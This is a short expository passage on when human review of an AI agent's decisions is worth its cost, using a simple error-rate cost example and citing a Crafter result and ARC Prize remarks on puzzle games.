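Much depends on how long human judgment remains worth its cost. Suppose checking a decision costs $1 and catches every mistake. If the agent is wrong once in a hundred decisions, checking is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $100. If unfamiliar work makes the agent wrong once in ten, checking is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $10. Unfamiliar work is therefore a reason to keep a person involved, as long as the person judges the new cases better than the agent does. People did so in Crafter, where a small model got further with their plans than with its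 own. Astra's efficiency suggests that this advantage is disappearing in short puzzle games, but ARC Prize notes that these games have fixed rules, no chance events and definite goals, unlike much of the work people do.
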